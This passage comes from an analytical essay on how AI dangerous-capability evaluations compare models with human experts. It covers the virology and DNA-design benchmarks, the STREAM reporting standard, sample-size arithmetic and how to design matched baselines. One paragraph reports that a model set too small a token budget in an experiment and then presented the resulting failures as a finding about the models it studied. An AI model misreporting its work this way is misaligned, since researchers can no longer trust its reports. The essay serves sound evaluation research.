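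The average doesn't describe a typical expert either, since nobody scored near 33%. On the screening task, similar arithmetic shows that the seven lowest-scoring of the 13 experts averaged less than 4%, while the other six all scored at least 39%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39%, well above the experts' mean, but beat only seven of the experts.

These scores are a poor measure of how well biologists design DNA, because the test required them to do it by writing code. *ABC-Bench* notes that an expert would more naturally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand, and several experts made programming mistakes. A biologist working with a programmer might have done far better. The experts also may not have tried hard, because *ABC-Bench* paid as little as $40 an hour and required only "reasonable effort".

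Other details favour the experts. *ABC-Bench* corrected simple syntax errors, such as wrong indentation, in their code before scoring it, and left out two incomplete submissions. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 also sometimes submitted code with wrong indentation. If the automatic grader failed the model for this, it was graded more strictly than the experts, though the effect is probably small compared with the effect of seven experts scoring zero.

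Feedback can matter more on a long task than on a quiz because it lets people change how they spend the remaining time. *ABC-Bench* suggests that its experts would probably have spent more time checking their later submissions if they had seen their earlier results. In the paper's separate laboratory experiment, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions for a robot that assembled harmless DNA, and a person gave it feedback by passing back any error messages. All three attempts produced the right DNA, a better rate than in the simulation, where the model didn't always check its own work.

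SecureBio's ABLE, a set of nine tasks that make up a protein design project, has expert scores for only three: planning the project, producing candidate designs and choosing the best ones. GPT-5.5 has no refusal-corrected score for planning, so it can be compared with experts on at most two of the nine. Gaps in coverage matter more here than on written tests, because a project can fail at any step, whereas a virology test can leave out some questions and still give a fair idea of a virologist's knowledge. If a model matched experts on eight steps and succeeded half as often as they did on the ninth, it would finish the project half as often, assuming the steps were independent. Expert scores on three steps can't show whether a model has such a weakness on one of the other six.

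### Would a professional accept the work?

The remaining baseline is a professional's finished work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human judges compare an agent's work on freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The share of projects where judges rated the agent's work at least as good rose from 2.5% for the best agent at the test's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 by mid-2026. Better software around the newer models explains part of the rise.

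Human level on this test is below 100%. If a second, equally good professional did the same projects, judges would prefer the original work about half the time, leaving aside ties. Without testing such a person, nobody knows whether human level is 50% or, if there are many ties, closer to 80%.

Epoch AI instead asks whether a model's work meets the standard it expects of its own employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 tasks in October 2026, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that graders used a list of requirements for each task, and that a task is fit to automate only if a model scores 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned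 no answer, and it presented those failures as a finding about the models. A researcher would reject this work, though an automatic check for a completed report might have passed it.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models and graded their work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but the same work was still below the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

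A model can average 82% without producing any acceptable work, because one serious flaw can make a report unacceptable. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. Employees also get comments on a draft and can revise it, so a standard for finished work puts a model that gets no comments at a disadvantage.

Epoch's standard is suitable for judging whether a model can replace an employee, since someone has to find and fix each mistake before publication. It is too strict for ruling out that a model could help an attacker, because a skilled attacker can repair flawed work.

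## What reports disclose and what a readable comparison needs

Readers can judge a comparison of a model with virologists, hackers or freelancers only if they know how both sides took the test. Wei and colleagues derived a checklist from research on AI evaluation and from measurement theory, the study of what test scores mean. They assessed the 115 human baselines in their review against it, and other researchers can use it to design, run and report their own.

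Evaluators cannot observe a skill such as troubleshooting directly, so they infer it from answers. In measurement theory, the skill being inferred is called the construct. A test is valid if its scores reflect the construct, and reliable if other graders or a comparable set of questions would give much the same scores. A virology quiz can be very reliable but still measure laboratory skill poorly if it mostly rewards people who have read the right papers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published the guidance *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance advises evaluators to define the construct precisely before testing, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards.

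A human baseline also has to represent the people named in the claim, so the number of experts and the way evaluators found them matter too. McCaslin and colleagues, citing the review, warn that many baselines rest on small samples, that recruitment can bias them, and that evaluators sometimes shorten the human test to save money. They recommend choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many experts a study needs to detect a gap of a given size. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the usual 5% significance level, the number of experts is roughly

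J = 7.84 × S²/d²,

where S is the standard deviation of the experts' scores. If S is 15 points, evaluators need about 18 experts to detect a 10-point gap and about 71 to detect a 5-point one. With ten experts, they can reliably detect only gaps of 13 points or more.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for including only the minimum. Three of the criteria apply to human baselines.

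| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The experts | How many there were, their field, and their education or experience | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their scores | A suitable summary statistic | Its uncertainty, the reason for choosing it, and important differences between the human test and the model's |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated them, and how long they spent on a typical question |

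A company that uses someone else's test has to repeat these details in its own report, because STREAM gives no credit for information published elsewhere. Readers then don't have to look up a baseline's history in an older paper.

The standard is too lenient about mismatches, though. A report can get half a point for its human scores without disclosing that the experts and the model answered different questions, and that difference can reverse a result.

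STREAM's sample answers also show how uncertain a well-reported baseline can be. In one invented example, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. They have eight hours, can search the web without AI help, and receive $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. A model that scored 70% would beat their average by eight points, but another 15 experts might well average just as high.

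If a test has no human baseline, STREAM requires the company to explain why. According to STREAM, most valid reasons will probably be either that testing people is infeasible because of cost, law or danger, or that it is uninformative because earlier models already score far above experts. The company must also give readers something else to compare the score with. For example, a company whose model is behind the leading ones can show that a stronger model scored higher.

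Another option is to ask experts what score would worry them. In STREAM's example, eight biosecurity specialists complete three rounds of a Delphi process, in which they revise their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers. They agree that a score of 45–65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher very concerning. Like OpenAI's survey of outside experts, this method produces opinions instead of test scores, but it may be the only practical way to set a threshold for a task that nobody can safely attempt.

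### Three company reports from 2025

Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which all three authors had helped to write. Two analysts usually scored each test independently. All three authors then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. The companies had published their reports before STREAM came out, so low marks don't mean that they ignored it.

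For their best-documented tests, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues also combined the best mark any of the three earned on each of 23 criteria into a hypothetical report. Even that report fully met only eight criteria, partly met eight and missed seven.

None of the reports gave both human scores and confidence intervals for the virology test, and a reader needs both to tell whether a model's lead over the experts could be due to chance. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for Gemini but left out human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic reported without confidence intervals.

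Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven criteria that no report met. No company published an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Stein-Perlman had also complained about the last omission. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but didn't explain how they would combine to change its decision.

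The lack of an example question matters most when a test is private. Anthropic's report covered a 33-question test of biological weapons knowledge, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan. A company can publish one question with the dangerous details blacked out, as OpenAI did in 2024.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. Some other companies had published too little to assess, or nothing at all, so reporting across the industry was probably worse.

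### Reporting in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 system cards give a threshold for each of their main biology tests, one of the things missing from the 2025 reports. But two of the cards label the ProtocolQA threshold differently.

A much larger survey suggests that poor documentation is still normal for AI tests in general. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected over 100,000 published results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. When a developer and an outside group both reported results for the same model and test, outside groups supplied 16.6% of the reproducibility details and developers supplied none.

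These are mostly general benchmarks, so the percentages don't carry over to dangerous-capability evaluations. A 40-point lead over virologists would also still mean something if the prompt template were missing. They also found something more worrying for risk testing, which is that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. When several organisations had reported scores for the same pair, those scores differed by more than 5% about half the time, so a single published score can look more certain than it is.

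AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluators that covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). SecureBio helped to develop it and follows it in every model assessment. SecureBio asks companies for versions of a model without safety training or filters, and states in its report if it had too little access. It refuses any funding that depends on the results, and discloses whether a company paid for the work. Companies can ask it to remove confidential business information but can't remove unfavourable findings.

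SecureBio's full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of SecureBio's own work against AEF-1. This is useful, but an outside review would be more convincing. The parts of the standard that SecureBio lists concern the evaluator's dealings with the company and the description of the model's test. An evaluator could meet all of them and still compare the model with too few experts, or with experts who answered different questions.

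NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) notes that good reporting can reveal that two evaluators used different methods, but can't establish that both methods measure the same construct. To find that out, someone has to run both methods on the same models. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs the group with Concordia AI for evaluators from China, the European Union, the UK and the US. The group plans to publish a shared reporting template and to work out which conditions evaluators must hold constant and which they need only report.

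### Designing a new comparison

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model can troubleshoot virology experiments as well as an ordinary virologist, because a novice would otherwise need a virologist's help. Since the comparison is with an ordinary virologist, the company should recruit working virologists from several institutions, rather than first-year students or only the field's leaders.

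Next, the evaluators have to divide up the questions. Few virologists would answer 120 questions, but if 24 of them answer 30 each, every question can get six expert answers. Within each specialty, the evaluators should assign questions at random, so that nobody is deliberately given a harder set. The model answers all 120, and the evaluators can then score it again on each virologist's 30.

Both sides need the same answer format and scoring rule. Tools are harder to match, so evaluators may learn more by varying them on purpose. Each virologist could answer half of their questions with web access and half without, and the model could take the whole test both ways. The results might look like this:

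| | Virologists without web (24%) | Virologists with web (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model without web (52%) | Model leads by 28 points | Model leads by 22 points |
| Model with web (55%) | Model leads by 31 points | Model leads by 25 points |

By choosing which one of the four leads to publish, a company could make its model look nine points better or worse. If it publishes all four, readers can see that web access makes little difference to the conclusion.

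Evaluators should choose their summary statistic before they see any scores. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, o1-preview scored between the median expert and the consensus. A company that chose its statistic after seeing such a result could call its model either better or worse than the experts. For a claim about ordinary virologists, the average difference between the model's and the experts' scores on matched questions is a sensible choice.

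Evaluators should also decide in advance what result would rule the capability out. For example, they might require the whole 95% confidence interval for the model's shortfall against the virologists to lie above 10 points, to allow for users who get more out of the model than the evaluators did. A shortfall of 20 points with a margin of 8 would then rule the capability out, but one of 15 points with the same margin would not. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer gives two government institutes five conditions before testing and agrees that meeting any three would raise the model's risk rating.

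The confidence interval has to allow for both the choice of virologists and the choice of questions. One method is to simulate thousands of studies by drawing virologists and questions at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and calculate the difference between the model's and the virologists' scores in each. The interval spans the middle 95% of these differences.

Results for individual questions can also show which kinds of questions produce a model's lead. If a test has equal numbers of questions about published facts and photographs of cells, a model that beats virologists by 40 points on the facts and ties with them on the photographs has an average lead of 20 points. A novice who needs help with a dying cell culture would get much less from the model than that average suggests.

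Some mismatches will remain, and the evaluators should publish a list of them. For each one, they should state which side it favours, or say that they don't know, and by roughly how much if they have an estimate.

### A bare claim rewritten

SecureBio's summary of its tests on GPT-6.2 Astra could easily reach readers in this form:

> GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on a virology test, compared with 21.6% for experts.

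Both numbers are correct, but a reader can't tell who the experts were or whether they took the same test. With details published by SecureBio, OpenAI, and Zhang and colleagues, the claim could read:

> On a 322-question virology test, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological classifiers correctly answered about 61% of the questions it didn't refuse, averaged over at least ten runs. Thirty-six virologists averaged about 22% (95% confidence interval roughly 18% to 26%). An answer counted as correct only if it marked every correct statement and no others. Each virologist answered only questions from their own areas of expertise, which favours the virologists. They could search the web, but they had at most 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, and these two limits favour the model. The model therefore answers such questions correctly more often than a typical virologist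 working alone. The test doesn't show whether the model outperforms a laboratory team or how much it would help a novice.

The confidence interval is an estimate based on OpenAI's figure of 30.8% for the 78th-percentile virologist. If the scores follow a bell curve, that person is 0.77 standard deviations above the mean of 22.1%, so the standard deviation is about 11 points. Dividing by √36 gives a standard error of about 1.9 points. The interval includes uncertainty from the sampling of virologists but not from the sampling of questions. The claim should also state whether the model could search the web, because the virologists could, and a difference in access would favour one side.

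### Objections to stricter baselines

Experts are expensive. At the $200 an hour in STREAM's example, hiring 36 virologists for ten hours each would cost $72,000. A leading AI company can easily afford that, but BioLP-bench's creator couldn't afford anyone more senior than graduate students. The number of experts needed depends on the gap between their score and the model's, and ten are enough if the model is 40 points ahead. Companies can also share a baseline, as xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI already do with SecureBio's virologists, although any flaw in it then affects all of their reports. Better disclosure would add very little to the cost. Reed and colleagues note that companies could fill some of the gaps in their reports by summarising the paper that introduced the test.

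Money helps less when a claim concerns the few hundred leading specialists in a field. Many would refuse to take part, and those who agreed might not be typical. A Delphi panel is probably the best available substitute.

Some details of a test could help an attacker, but the number of experts, their training and their time limit are very unlikely to be among them. STREAM lets a company show dangerous details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the report. Readers still have to trust that body, but this is better than having to trust only the company. In an essay summarised by UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute similarly favours openness about methods while withholding hazardous data.

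Secrecy conflicts more directly with analyzing individual questions. SecureBio publishes only overall scores, so that companies can't train their models to do well on particular questions. It could still label the questions randomly and publish how many experts answered each one, along with how far the model was ahead of or behind each expert. That would let outsiders check for uneven coverage without learning which questions the model got wrong.

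A more serious problem is that baselines become outdated when evaluators revise the questions or models far outscore the experts. For example, if two models both outscore all of SecureBio's virologists, comparing them with the virologists can't show which model is more dangerous. At that point, evaluators should spend their money on harder tests or uplift studies instead of a more precise baseline for the old test. Until then, they can make a baseline last longer by keeping each expert's answer to each question. They can then rescore the answers if the key changes, and reuse the answers to questions that stay the same after a revision.

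Using earlier models instead of experts as the baseline would be cheaper, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect. If six successive models each score five points higher than the one before, each comparison shows only a small improvement, but the total gain is 30 points.

Finally, identical conditions can be unfair. A prompt that suits one model may confuse another, and a test written for models may need a new interface before people can use it comfortably. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what a model can do. The same approach makes sense for people. Half an hour is plenty for a model but short for a virologist, so evaluators should base the time limit on the situation they are worried about. If a novice could wait a day for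 an expert's advice, the experts in the baseline should also have a day to answer.
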